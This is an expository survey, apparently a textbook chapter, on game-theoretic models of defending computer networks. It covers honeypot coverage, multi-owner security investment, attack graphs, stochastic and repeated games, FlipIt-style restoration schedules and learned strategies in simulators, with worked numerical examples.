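With three attacks, the attacker always strikes B and C, and sends the third attack to A three-quarters of the time and to D otherwise. D was not valuable enough to attack before, but it becomes worth attacking once the attacker has struck the better nodes. The defender stops defending C and shifts that protection to A. With four attacks, the attacker strikes every node, so the defender guards the most valuable one.

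More attacks can also cancel the benefit of splitting a fixed total value across more nodes. If the attacker can always strike half of the nodes and a total of 50 is split equally, the defender's loss is 8.75 on two nodes, 13.1 on four and 15.75 on ten. Each node is worth less in a larger network, but the attacker captures more of them.

In Chen and colleagues' model, the defender chooses the coverage before knowing how many targets the attacker will strike. The defender gives each possible number a probability and looks for the coverage that does best on average. The calculation is easier because, for any given coverage, an attacker who can strike one more target keeps the same targets and adds the next best one.

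### An experiment with people

The basic game does not predict how often people will attack when attacking and abstaining have equal payoffs. Katakwar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Network Size on Adversarial Decisions in a Deception Game*, tested this with 60 people recruited online, who played the attacker against networks of 2, 6 or 12 servers. Half the servers in each network were honeypots, so protection grew in proportion to network size.

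In each of 29 rounds, participants could first probe some servers and then attack one or none. Attacking a real server earned 10 points and attacking a honeypot lost 10. A probe returned an answer about whether the server was real, but in 14 rounds every answer was false, and participants did not know which rounds. Following the answers would have earned about a third of a point per attack on a network of any size, so participants had almost nothing to gain or lose on average by attacking.

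| Servers | Attacked a real server | Attacked a honeypot | Did not attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

An attack was no more likely to hit a real server on the larger networks. About 48 per cent of attacks hit one on networks of 6 or 12 servers, compared with 58 per cent on networks of 2. But participants attacked in nearly every round on the larger networks and in fewer than half the rounds on the smallest. They therefore hit real servers more often in total on the larger networks, even though the share of honeypots was the same at every size.

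Katakwar and colleagues suggest that people facing two servers remember past outcomes more easily and so play more cautiously. Another possible explanation is that people who have spent more effort probing are more inclined to attack. Participants could probe one server on the smallest network, three on the middle one and six on the largest. They were not experienced attackers, and each earned about $0.70.

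Katakwar and colleagues advise breaking large networks into smaller ones that contain honeypots. Their experiment doesn't test this advice directly, because a participant who backed away from two servers had no other network to attack, whereas an intruder facing six small networks could try each in turn.

### Computing strategies for large networks

A defender with one unit of protection has only as many choices as there are nodes. With several units, the number of possible assignments grows very fast. In an example from Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 10 units can be assigned to 100 targets in 1.7 × 10¹³ ways, and a payoff matrix would need a row for each.

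The solution is to list the probability that the defender covers each target, instead of listing assignments. This works because a player's payoff depends only on which target the attacker strikes and whether the defender is covering it. With 100 targets, the defender's strategy then needs 100 numbers and the payoffs need 400.

The defender still has to turn the probabilities back into actual assignments. Kiekintveld and colleagues proved that this is always possible if any unit can cover any target, no probability is above 1, and the probabilities add up to the number of units. The four-node network with two units shows one simple way to do it. The equilibrium coverage is 0.76 for A, 0.68 for B, 0.52 for C and 0.04 for D, and the loss is 3.36. Lay these four lengths end to end on a line of length 2. Then pick a random point between 0 and 1, and a second point exactly 1 further along. The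 defender protects the two nodes on which the points land:

| First point | Protected nodes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.44 | A and B | 0.44 |
| 0.44 to 0.76 | A and C | 0.32 |
| 0.76 to 0.96 | B and C | 0.20 |
| 0.96 to 1 | B and D | 0.04 |

Node A appears in the first two rows, which add up to 0.76, and every node gets exactly the coverage it needs. No node's segment is longer than 1, so the two points never land on the same node. This method never uses more assignments than there are nodes.

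On random games with 20 targets and 5 units, the fastest earlier method took 4.68 minutes on average, while Kiekintveld and colleagues' method of solving for coverage probabilities took 0.002 seconds. ORIGAMI, the levelling procedure, solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 units in about an hour and a half.

These methods work less well when a unit can cover only certain combinations of targets. Suppose one unit can protect either the first and second of three targets or the second and third. The defender can't cover the first and third half the time each and never cover the second, because both choices include the second. A list of coverage probabilities may therefore be impossible to achieve with any mix of assignments.

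Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) proved in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* that computing the defender's Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard in general when the attacker can make several attacks at once. This means that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. However, games equivalent to a zero-sum game, such as the four-node network with equal exploit costs, remain easy to solve.

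Park and Dagher report that their timings grew exponentially without their heuristics, but those timings are weak evidence on these questions. Their defender has one honeypot, so the number of assignments equals the number of nodes rather than growing exponentially. They describe no network with more than four nodes, and three sizes are too few to distinguish exponential growth from slower growth.

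The heuristics probably save time by making the games smaller. If they only make the attacker drop unprofitable exploits, the nodes worth 10 and 5 each have no exploit worth using in about a third of the runs, so the program has fewer of the attacker's options to compare. The rule would save no time on a network where every node is always worth attacking.

Games on connected networks are harder to solve, because a strategy has to specify what to do in every situation that may arise. A common approach, called double oracle, starts with a few strategies for each side and solves that small game. It then finds each side's best reply to the solution, adds the replies to the game and repeats. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) note in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* that the computation such methods need grows faster than the network.

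Their remedy is a small program that learns which devices matter and limits the search to them. The number of devices searched grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so on a network of 10,000 devices the search considers four at a time. The method earned higher average payoffs than six alternatives at every size from 10 to 10,000 devices, but each setting was run only twice, and the margins of error were large on the smallest network. The averages combine the attacker's and defender's payoffs, so they don't show which side benefits from a larger network.

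The solutions are also approximate. If ignoring the other devices lowers a player's payoff by at most some amount at each step, the total loss is at most 100 times that amount at the discount rate used in the experiments. This bound is therefore useful only if the program almost never leaves out an important device.

### When each owner decides alone

The models so far have one defender protecting the whole network. On the internet, many owners each protect their own machines and affect one another's safety. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents*, modeled owners who can each pay for protection, pay for self-insurance such as backups, or do nothing. Attacks arrive with a fixed probability, and the effect of the number of owners depends on how their efforts combine.

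In the total-effort game, everyone's safety depends on the average level of protection. An example is a file that many computers share, where an attacker tries to slow down the transfer. One of N owners bears the full cost of protecting a machine but raises the average by only 1/N, so protection is worthwhile only if

cost of protection < (probability of attack × loss)/N.

An owner who expects to lose 20 has a reason to pay for protection only if it costs less than 10 in a network of two owners, less than 2 with ten owners and less than 0.2 with a hundred. Everyone might be better off if all the owners paid, but in a large network almost nobody has a reason to.

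In the weakest-link game, the least protected machine determines everyone's safety, as when one weak password lets an intruder into a whole company. If even one owner finds self-insurance cheaper than protection, full protection collapses, because the others would be paying for protection that doesn't keep them safe. If each owner independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding self-insurance cheaper, ten owners can sustain full protection about 60 per cent of the time, and a hundred owners less than 1 per cent of the time.

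In the best-shot game, by contrast, the best-protected machine determines everyone's safety. For example, a document that censors want to remove survives as long as one computer still holds it. In this game, one owner protects and the rest rely on that owner. Owners are less likely to settle into this arrangement when there are more of them, assuming that they start from random levels of protection and then react to one another.

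The weakest-target game is closest to the four-node network, because the attacker strikes only the least protected machine. In this game, Grossklags and colleagues expect more owners to protect themselves as the network grows. In a small group, each owner runs a high risk of being the weakest and tends to buy self-insurance instead.

Separate owners may protect too little when they share the benefits of protection, but too much when protection mainly moves the attack to someone else. In *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games*, several defenders each protect their own identical targets, and one attacker strikes the target least likely to be protected. Each defender gains by being slightly better protected than the others, which sends the attacker elsewhere without making the network as a whole safer. The paper describes over-investment as the likely result and proves that the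 defenders may have no equilibrium, even if they randomise.

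## What changes when one compromised node opens the way to others?

The basic game assumes that a break-in at one node leaves the others as safe as before. Real intruders often start with a poorly defended machine and use what they find there, such as stored passwords, to reach a better target. Security engineers call this lateral movement and map the possible routes in an attack graph. Its points are the machines or accounts an intruder can control. An arrow from one point to another means that controlling the first makes an exploit against the second possible.

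A node worth little in itself can become valuable because of its position in the network. On the four-node network with phishing everywhere, node D is worth only 5, so the defender leaves it undefended and the attacker ignores it. Suppose D stores an administrator's password that gives the attacker access to A, worth 20, with probability 0.7 and at no further cost. Suppose also that the honeypot on the direct route to A doesn't catch an intruder who comes from D. A break-in at D then brings the attacker 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 19 on average, and the expected damage of an attack on D rises from 3.5 to 13.3.

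| | Coverage of A | B | C | D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D leads nowhere | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0 | 6.46 |
| D leads to A | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.38 | 8.27 |

The basic formulas still work here because D's value can include the benefit of its position. They stop working when the order of the break-ins matters, or when protecting one node also stops attacks on others.

The number of entry points also matters. If each of n entry points fails independently with probability 0.05, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.40 for 10 entry points and 0.92 for 50. To keep that probability at 0.05 with 50 entry points, the defender would have to cut each one's failure rate to about 0.001. This calculation applies to an intruder who tries every entry point. An intruder who makes only one attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, however many entry points there are.

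### Guarding routes

In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), sensors sit on the links of a network, and an intruder chooses an entry point, a target and a route between them. The chance of arriving undetected is the product of the chances of passing each link unseen. An intruder who knows where the sensors are can find the safest route quickly, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the task becomes finding the shortest path through the network.

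Random placement is harder to analyse. Suppose the defender moves one perfect sensor between the two links of a single route, so that it watches each link half the time. No intruder gets through, because the sensor is always on one link or the other, yet multiplying the chances of passing each link unseen would give a quarter. The defender therefore has to plan whole placements, whereas in the basic game a list of coverage probabilities fully describes the defender's strategy.

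The players still need to randomise. Lin and colleagues show that with two separate routes and one sensor, no pair of fixed choices is stable, for the same reason as in the two-node game. However, the computation is no longer easy. Finding the best fixed placement is NP-hard even when the sensors are perfect and the only limit is their number. On networks small enough to solve exactly, their approximate method for random placements came within half a per cent of the defender's exact payoff on average.

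### A game that changes as nodes fall

In *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes*, Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar (2010) model a network that changes during the attack. They use a stochastic game, a set of linked games in which the outcome of each round, together with chance, determines which game comes next. Each game corresponds to a state of the network, defined by which nodes have been compromised. A network of three nodes has eight states, and one of twenty nodes would have more than a million.

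Nodes depend on one another in two ways, the first of which concerns value. In a mobile phone network, many transmitters stop working if the controller above them fails, so part of each transmitter's value belongs to the controller. In the three-node example, the nodes are worth 10, 10 and 20 on their own. Node 2 depends on node 1 for a fifth of its value, and nodes 1 and 2 each depend on node 3 for a tenth of theirs. The effective values are therefore 11, 7 and 22. The total is still 40, because dependence only moves value between nodes.

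The second concerns vulnerability. Each node receives "support" from itself and others, and loses some of it when a supporting node is compromised. With full support, an attack succeeds with probability 0.4 on an undefended node and 0.2 on a defended one. With no support, these probabilities rise to 0.7 and 0.5.

In each round, the attacker strikes one node and the defender guards one. If the attack succeeds, the attacker earns the node's effective value and the game moves to a new state. If it fails in the opening state, the game ends with probability 0.3 and otherwise starts again. In later states, a failure may also let the defender restore all the nodes.

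To solve the game, Nguyen and colleagues add to each immediate payoff the average value of the state that follows. They start by guessing that every state is worth nothing, solve all the games, put the answers back in as better guesses, and repeat. The values settled after 56 rounds. Their results give these payoffs for the attacker in the opening state, including future gains:

| Node struck | Defender guards it | Defender guards another node |
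|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| Node 2 | 16.6 | 18.9 |
| Node 3 | 19.3 | 24.1 |

At equilibrium, the attacker attacks node 1 with probability 0.61 and node 3 with probability 0.39. The defender guards node 3 with probability 0.93 and node 1 with probability 0.07. The attacker never attacks node 2 because it yields at most 18.9, while the other two yield an expected 19.6.

The defender guards node 3 so closely because it is a good target even when protected, yielding the attacker 19.3, almost as much as an unguarded node 1. The attack probabilities must make the defender gain equally from guarding either node. A guard reduces the loss from an attack by 3.05 at node 1 and by 4.82 at node 3. The attacker therefore strikes node 1 more often, with probability 0.61, compared with 0.39 for node 3, which makes the expected reduction about 1.87 at either node (0.61 × 3.05 ≈ 0.39 × 4.82).

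If the game had only one round, the attacker would never strike node 1, because the immediate payoff is 5.06 from attacking a guarded node 3 and only 4.4 from attacking an unguarded node 1. With future rounds, attacking the unguarded node 1 becomes the better choice for two reasons. It succeeds more often, 40 per cent of the time against 23, and only a failure can end the game. Taking node 1 first also leaves the more valuable node 3 for later, so the game is worth 18.0 to the attacker after node 1 falls, compared with 15.8 after node 3 falls. Node 1 isn't a stepping stone in the usual sense, because it doesn't support the other nodes and its fall makes neither of them easier to break into.

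The defender's plan also has to change with the state. Once node 3 has fallen, the defender guards node 1 two-thirds of the time and node 2 the rest of the time, although node 2 got no protection at the start. Looking ahead reduces the defender's loss only slightly in this example. A defender who always guarded node 3 in the opening state, and played every later state well, would lose 20.1 instead of 19.6. The calculation assumes that both sides know the state and all the probabilities, which Nguyen and colleagues note is often untrue in practice.

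### When every node on the path can stop the attack

Protection at one node can shield the nodes behind it. *Attack and interception in networks* (Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta, 2023) models an attacker who must travel through a network to reach a target, like a smuggler crossing several borders. Each node has its own defender, who chooses the probability x_j of stopping any attack that arrives, at a cost of x_j²/2. An attack succeeds only if it gets past every node on the path, including the target. The target's defender then loses V_j, a value between 0 and 1, and the attacker gains the same amount.

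For a node that the attacker can reach without passing another target, the basic coverage formula still holds, with U for the attacker's payoff:

x_j = 1 − U/V_j.

For a node behind another target k, the attacker must be indifferent between stopping at k and going on to j. Going on multiplies the chance of success by 1 − x_j and changes the prize from V_k to V_j, so V_j(1 − x_j) = V_k and

x_j = 1 − V_k/V_j.

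As in the basic game, the attacker randomises unless one node is worth much more than the rest, and more valuable nodes are harder to break into. The attacker's chance of getting past a target on the route is inversely proportional to the target's value, so an attacker who can reach a node only through other targets goes through the least valuable of them. Targets rise in value along any route the attacker uses.

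A rise in a node's value, however, can now hurt the attacker. Take two nodes, the second worth 0.8. The equations give these payoffs for the attacker as the first becomes more valuable:

| | First node worth 0.6 | First node worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The second node lies behind the first | 0.406 | 0.359 |
| The attacker can reach both directly | 0.442 | 0.466 |

When the second node lies behind the first, the first node's defender raises the chance of interception from 0.32 to 0.49 in response to the higher stake, which also stops attacks on the second node. The route is not the only possible cause. These defenders can buy more protection, so a rise in a node's value can hurt the attacker even without shared routes if the node is worth more than twice the attacker's payoff. In the basic game, where the defender's protection is fixed and both sides value the nodes alike, a rise in value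 never reduces the loss.

A new link can hurt the attacker too. Bloch and colleagues put a node worth 0.25 in front of one worth 0.8, then give the attacker a direct link to the second. The attacker's payoff falls by a third of one per cent, from 0.2428 to 0.2420. (They print 0.2456 for the first figure, which doesn't solve their own equations, but the payoff falls either way.) The second node's defender, no longer shielded by the first, buys more protection, and the attacker turns to the first node more often, so that node's defender buys more protection too. The effect resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

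These defenders care only about attacks on themselves, so they ignore the benefit to the nodes behind them. With a single defender for the whole network, that changes. Bloch and colleagues compare the two arrangements on a line of three nodes:

| Node | Value | Interception, separate defenders | Interception, single defender | Attack probability, separate defenders | Attack probability, single defender |
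|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

The single defender protects node 2 even though nobody attacks it directly. This protection would be wasted in the basic game, but here it stops attacks from passing through node 2 to node 3. Joint defence reduces the attacker's payoff from 0.44 to 0.25 and the defenders' total cost (damage plus protection) from 0.49 to 0.42.

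The first node may be worse off under joint defence, since it does most of the work of protecting the others. In a variant with the middle node worth 0.65, joint defence raises the first node's expected cost from 0.116 to 0.197. The other owners might then have to pay its owner to take part. This is the opposite of what happens when separate owners overprotect their nodes to push an attacker towards someone else.

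Finding the attack set is harder on a network than in the basic game, where one can add nodes in order of expected damage. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński (2023) solved this problem for separate defenders in *Computation of Nash Equilibria of Attack and Defense Games on Networks*. They first remove the "linkers", nodes that have no direct link to the attacker and whose neighbours are all more valuable. The attacker never strikes a linker, because reaching it means passing a more valuable target. After removing a linker, they connect its neighbours to one another to preserve the routes through it.

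On the remaining network, the attack set again consists of the most valuable nodes down to some cut-off, and the program tests each possible cut-off. Its running time grows at most with the fourth power of the number of nodes, so doubling the network can make it up to 16 times longer. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński point out that a linker may still be worth protecting if the defenders coordinate, since it may be the only route to a valuable node.

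### When one node decides the fate of the network

Sometimes the defender cares about a whole system rather than any single node. In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2010) combine weakest-link networks, which fail if any node falls, with best-shot networks, which fail only if every node falls. The attacker wins by bringing down one network, so the defender must protect them all.

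Both sides choose how much force to commit to each node and pay for every unit. The larger force takes the node, and ties go to the defender. Let v_D be the defender's stake in keeping the whole system and v_A the attacker's stake in breaking it. The outcome depends on the defender's exposure:

exposure = nodes in weakest-link networks + sum of 1/n over the best-shot networks,

where n is the number of nodes in each best-shot network. If v_D is at least v_A × exposure, the defender has the upper hand and ends up with v_D − v_A × exposure on average, while the attacker averages zero.

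Suppose a company has four machines that must all work and two backup servers, at least one of which must survive. Its exposure is 4 + 1/2 = 4.5. If the company's stake is 90 and the attacker's is 10, the attacker does not attack half the time, attacks the set of four machines 44 per cent of the time and attacks the backups 6 per cent of the time. The system fails a quarter of the time.

Kovenock and Roberson prove that in every equilibrium of the game, the attacker strikes only one network, chosen at random. A strike on the chain targets one machine, while a strike on the backups has to hit both. In one equilibrium, the defender assigns the same randomly chosen amount of force to each of the four machines. An attacker who sends force against two of them therefore uses more force but wins no more often than by sending the larger force alone. The basic game assumes a single attack, whereas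 here the attacker chooses to strike only one network.

The effect of network size reverses. In the basic game, the defender can add any number of low-value nodes without loss, provided they don't open the way to other nodes. In the company's chain, each extra machine lowers the defender's payoff by 10, the attacker's whole stake, whatever the machine is worth on its own. Going from four machines to eight cuts the defender's payoff from 45 to 5 and raises the chance of an attack from 50 to 94 per cent. Spare nodes help the defender, but with diminishing returns. The second backup server raises the defender's payoff by 5, and a third would add only 1.67. Unlike low-value nodes in the basic game, no machine in the chain can stay unprotected permanently. If the company's stake were below 45, though, the attacker would always attack, and the defender would sometimes protect nothing.

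A single network can combine best-shot and weakest-link structures. *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) models a defender who wants every node to stay connected to every other. The attacker needs to take out a cut set, a group of nodes whose loss splits the network. Each cut set works like a best-shot network, because the attacker must take out every node in it. The whole network works like a weakest-link network, because losing any one cut set splits it. Suppose two single routers and one group of three parallel routers each form a cut set. When the attacker attacks, it targets each single router with probability 3/7 and the group with probability 1/7. The defender protects one router from each cut set, choosing at random within the group of three.

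The attacker's focus on one node at a time depends on the rule that the larger force always wins. Clark and Konrad studied a contest in which each side's chance of taking a node equals its share of the force committed there. Kovenock and Roberson report that the attacker in that game strikes every node on which the network depends. Laboratory experiments have tested both predictions. A defender who doesn't know which rule is more realistic can't count on facing one attack at a time.

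### Which network to build

So far the defender has taken the network as given. In *Secure and efficient networks* (Stupak, 2023), the defender first decides which nodes to link and then plays the basic game on that network. A node's value is the number of its links, so each new link adds 2 to the network's total value, one at each end. Each link costs c, which is at most 2. The attacker sees the network and attacks one node, while the defender protects one or more.

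The expected loss from the attack follows the same formula as before, (k − 1)/H for one unit of protection. It is lowest on a star, where every other node is linked only to a central one, and highest on a complete network, where every node is linked to every other. But a star also has the fewest links and so the least value. For five nodes and one unit of protection, the best choice depends on the cost of a link:

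| Network | Links | Node values | Expected loss | Best when a link costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.20 | less than 1.60 |
| Maxi-core | 7 | 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 1.60 to 1.65 |
| Star | 4 | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | more than 1.65 |

Stupak's maxi-core network has a few core nodes linked to every other node, and outer nodes with fewer links. With five nodes, only the two core nodes are in the attack set, so the loss is 2. The three outer nodes are worth exactly 2 each, the most value they can add without giving the attacker a better target.

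The star is the best network only when links cost almost as much as they bring in. The range of costs that favours a maxi-core network is also narrow, and it shrinks as the network grows. With 19 nodes it runs from 1.8947 to 1.8952. A network with an even number of nodes never has a maxi-core solution, because the required link counts are impossible. These results come from proofs for a simplified problem and a computer search of networks with up to 20 nodes, which was exhaustive only up to ten.

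Stupak contrasts these findings with earlier work by Goyal and Vigier, in which a star with a protected centre is usually best. The results differ partly because Goyal and Vigier's nodes are all equally valuable, so extra links bring no gain, and partly because their attacks spread from node to node. In Stupak's game a successful attack takes only one node, so links make nodes more valuable without making them easier to reach, which favours dense networks. If a break-in can travel along links, each link also gives the intruder another way to reach other nodes, and the prices in the table do not include that risk.

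## What changes when the two sides meet again and again?

Most of the games so far end after one attack, but real intruders return to the same network. Researchers use the word "repeated" for very different situations. Park and Dagher's 1,000 runs are separate games that don't affect one another, so their average only estimates the payoff of a single encounter. In a true repeated game, the same two sides play many times, and each can see some of the other's past moves and adapt. In a game with a state, earlier moves change the condition of the network in later rounds. In the stochastic game with three dependent nodes, for example, a node the attacker captures stays under the attacker's control until the defender recovers it.

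### What each side can learn

Repetition by itself changes little when both sides know the payoffs and play well. On the four-node network with phishing everywhere, the defender can hold the average loss to 6.46 per round by playing the equilibrium odds, even against an attacker who remembers every earlier round. By playing its own equilibrium odds, the attacker can guarantee average damage of at least 6.46 per round, whatever the defender has learned. The defender's expected loss over 100 rounds is therefore 646 when both play this way.

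Past rounds matter when one side chooses its moves with the wrong probabilities or doesn't know what the other wants. Suppose the defender of the two-node network protects the database 50 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent. An attacker who has watched 100 placements can tell which of the two rates the defender is using about five times in six. The attacker can then exploit the mistake and raise the average loss from 8.4 to 10.5, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

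The defender can also learn from past attacks, which are evidence of how the attacker values the nodes. The coverage formulas depend on those values. On the four-node network, for example, a single attack on the unprotected node D would suggest that the attacker cares more about getting in somewhere than about doing the most damage. The defender can learn this way only if it notices the attacks, and an attacker who knows that the defender is learning may attack the expected nodes for a while to hide a different aim.

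When the game repeats, a defender who can't cover every node at once also has to decide how often to return to each one, and an attacker has to decide when to strike.

### Fighting for time in control

*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2015) models an endless contest where payoffs depend on how long each side controls each node. It extends FlipIt, a game proposed after a stealthy attack on the security company RSA. In FlipIt, either side can seize a single resource at any moment, with a deduction from its payoff for each move.

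In the extended game, an attack on node j costs the attacker C_j and takes time a_j to succeed. A defensive move costs D_j and restores the node at once, even if an attack is still under way. The attacker gains r_j per unit of time while holding the node, and the defender loses the same amount. Replacing a server's secret key is an example of a defensive move. It shuts out anyone who has stolen the old key, and the administrator doesn't need to know whether anyone has.

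The attacker sees every defensive move and knows the state of every node, while the defender cannot observe the attacker. The defender can make at most B moves per unit of time across the whole network, and the attacker can have at most M attacks in progress at once, on average.

If the defender restores node j m_j times per unit of time, and the attacker responds to each restoration with an immediate attack with probability q_j, the payoffs at that node per unit of time are:

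defender's loss = q_j r_j(1 − m_j a_j) + m_j D_j

attacker's gain = q_j[r_j(1 − m_j a_j) − m_j C_j].

The term 1 − m_j a_j is the fraction of time that an attacker who always strikes back holds the node. The basic game's success probability no longer appears, because every attack succeeds if the defender leaves it enough time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the attacker should strike either immediately after a restoration or not at all until the next one, since waiting only shortens the time in control. They also prove that the defender should restore each node at regular intervals if the attacker makes this choice with the same odds each time. Suppose an attack takes two hours. If the defender restores the node every four hours, the attacker holds it for four hours in every eight. If the gaps alternate between one hour and seven, the defender restores the node just as often, but the attacker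 holds it for five hours in every eight.

Randomising helps in the basic game because a predictable guard lets the attacker strike where the guard isn't. In the repeated game, a restoration removes an intruder who is already inside, and the attacker can't avoid it even by knowing when it will come. Irregular gaps between restorations can even give the attacker useful information. If the length of each gap depends on the one before, an attacker with limited resources can save them for the gaps that are likely to be long.

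Attacking node j is no longer profitable once the defender restores it at least r_j/(r_j a_j + C_j) times per unit of time, where r_j is the node's value per unit of time, a_j is how long an attack takes and C_j is the attacker's cost per attack. Zhang and colleagues give an example with five nodes worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 per unit of time, in which an attack takes two units of time and every move costs either side 1. The defender can make only 0.5 restorations per unit of time. Deterring attacks on the most valuable node takes about 0.45, and deterring attacks on all five takes about 2.06.

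They let the defender announce the frequencies first and then raised the attacker's limit, M, from 0 to 1. Against a weak attacker, the defender protected every node, the valuable ones more often. Past a certain strength, the defender gave up some of the low-value nodes and protected the others more often. The payoff formulas show why. Here are the defender's losses per unit of time under two simple plans:

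| Plan | Attacker's limit 0.3 | Attacker's limit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore every node once every 10 units of time | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| Restore the node worth 5 every 2.2 units, the node worth 4 every 22 units, and the others never | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Each restoration forces the attacker to spend effort retaking the node. With a limit of 0.3, the attacker can keep retaking only one and a half of the five nodes under the first plan, so even rare restorations protect the rest. Under the second plan, the attacker takes the three neglected nodes once and keeps them without further effort. An attacker with a limit of 1 can retake everything, so thin protection achieves little, and the defender does better by making the most valuable node not worth attacking.

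A network in this game always has at least one Nash equilibrium, but it may have several, some better for the defender than others. In one two-node example, the defender loses about 1.02 per unit of time in the equilibrium where both nodes get some protection, and between 1.13 and 1.17 in those where only one does. If the two sides choose strategies from different equilibria, the result may not be an equilibrium, unlike in security games with a single attack. In the two-node tests, a defender who committed first by announcing its defense frequencies always did better than in a Nash equilibrium.

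More resources sometimes hurt the attacker. In one type of equilibrium, the defender had spare moves and responded to a stronger attacker by restoring both nodes more often, which lowered the attacker's payoff.

These results assume that both sides know all the costs, values and attack times, and that compromising one node doesn't help the attacker reach another. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the length of each attack in advance so they could find the equilibria.

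### An attacker who sees, guesses or learns the defence

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies an intruder who is already inside a network and moves along its links towards a target while the defender is away. It extends Cut-the-Rope, an earlier game in which the intruder commits to a whole route in advance, by letting the intruder decide at each node where to go next.

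The defender protects a fixed number of nodes and returns at random moments. Protection is perfect, so an intruder who passes through a protected node fails. If the intruder takes λ steps per unit of time on average and the defender returns μ times, the chance of completing n steps before the defender returns is

(λ/(λ + μ))ⁿ.

In the experiments λ is 2 and μ is 1, so the attacker has a 44 per cent chance of completing a two-step route and a 13 per cent chance of completing a five-step one. If the defender returned twice as often, these chances would fall to 25 and 3 per cent. If the defender returned at the original rate but at exactly regular intervals, they would be 59 and 5 per cent. Regular visits make long routes harder because they rule out the occasional long absence those routes need, and make short routes easier because they rule out the very short absences that stop an intruder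 close to the target.

Kouam and Rass call the game repeated, but the payoff is the chance that the intruder reaches a target during one absence of the defender. The defender receives no alerts, never revises the plan, and treats the intruder as equally likely to be at any node other than a target. The past affects the game only through what the intruder knows about the defence, and Kouam and Rass compare three cases of that knowledge.

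An intruder who sees the defence knows exactly which nodes are protected, and is therefore a stronger opponent than the attacker in the Stackelberg games above, who knows only the probability that each node is protected. On the two-node network, an attacker who could see where the defender had placed the honeypot would raise the defender's lowest achievable loss from 8.4 to 14. A blind intruder picks the best route on the assumption that every node is equally likely to be protected, so the defender can work out that route and block it. An intruder who learns from frequencies bases its beliefs on how often each node has appeared protected, and the defender can influence those beliefs by choosing what to reveal. Because the defender knows them only roughly, it samples many possible beliefs and chooses the placement that does best on average.

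A six-node example shows what the information is worth. Two short routes lead to the target, one through node B and one through node C, and each succeeds with probability 0.80 if unprotected. A longer route succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender can protect one node. An intruder who sees the placement takes a free short route and always succeeds with probability 0.80. But suppose the defender has led the intruder to believe that C is slightly more likely to be protected than B. The intruder then goes through B, and a defender who protects B stops every attack. (The printed example has the intruder choose the node that seems more likely to be protected, which is backwards, but the argument works with B and C exchanged.)

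Kouam and Rass prove that a defender who plans for such beliefs never does worse on average than against an intruder who sees everything, since a mistaken belief can't help the intruder. The defender does strictly better when a slight change of belief would switch the intruder's route and another placement would exploit the switch. But this requires the defender to know roughly what the intruder believes, and the intruder to take the evidence at face value, since a suspicious intruder would go through C instead.

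Tossing a coin between B and C would avoid this guessing. It holds the intruder's success to 0.40 even if the intruder knows the odds, as long as the result stays secret. Kouam and Rass allow only fixed placements because they argue that administrators need clear instructions and find random ones hard to carry out. In this example, an intruder who knows the defender's strategy succeeds twice as often against a fixed placement as against the coin toss.

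They tested their placements on attack graphs of three systems. In the smallest, an industrial robot arm with 9 nodes, the best placements were close to the targets, where routes converge. In the second, a mobile robot with 16 nodes, all three assumptions about the intruder's knowledge led to the same placements, because most routes had to pass through a few nodes. With five protected nodes, the intruder succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent under the simple rule of protecting the nodes on the shortest routes.

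The third system, a deliberately insecure web application with 33 nodes, had several independent routes and no single bottleneck, so the best placement depended on what the intruder knew. Under the best placements, the intruder's success fell from about 37.5 per cent with one protected node to 9 per cent with five. With five nodes chosen by the shortest-route rule, it was 27.5 per cent. Blocking one short route only sends the intruder down another, so the best placements tended to protect nodes shared by more than one route, such as a database on two of them.

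These figures all depend on perfect detection. Kouam and Rass name this as a limitation, along with the defender's inability to learn from what the sensors find.

### Learned strategies in simulated networks

Formulas become unworkable when past moves affect the network's current state, neither side sees the whole network, and each side can make many kinds of move. Researchers then build a simulator and let programs learn strategies by playing in it.

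CyGym, Lanier and Vorobeychik's simulator, records each device's operating system, applications and condition. Devices run units of work that earn the defender money, so the defender loses income when a defensive action takes a device offline. The defender can scan for intruders, clean a device, update its software, block a link, save a copy of the network's state or restore an earlier copy, which loses the work done since. The attacker earns a reward in every time step for each device it holds, until the defender recovers that device.

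The attacker has to discover devices by probing, while the defender sees how the devices are set up but not which ones the attacker controls. To detect attacks, the defender relies on warnings from software trained to recognize normal traffic. The attacker may also have a zero-day, an exploit that the defender doesn't know about. The defender knows only how likely each possible zero-day is, and learns which one the attacker has when the attacker uses it.

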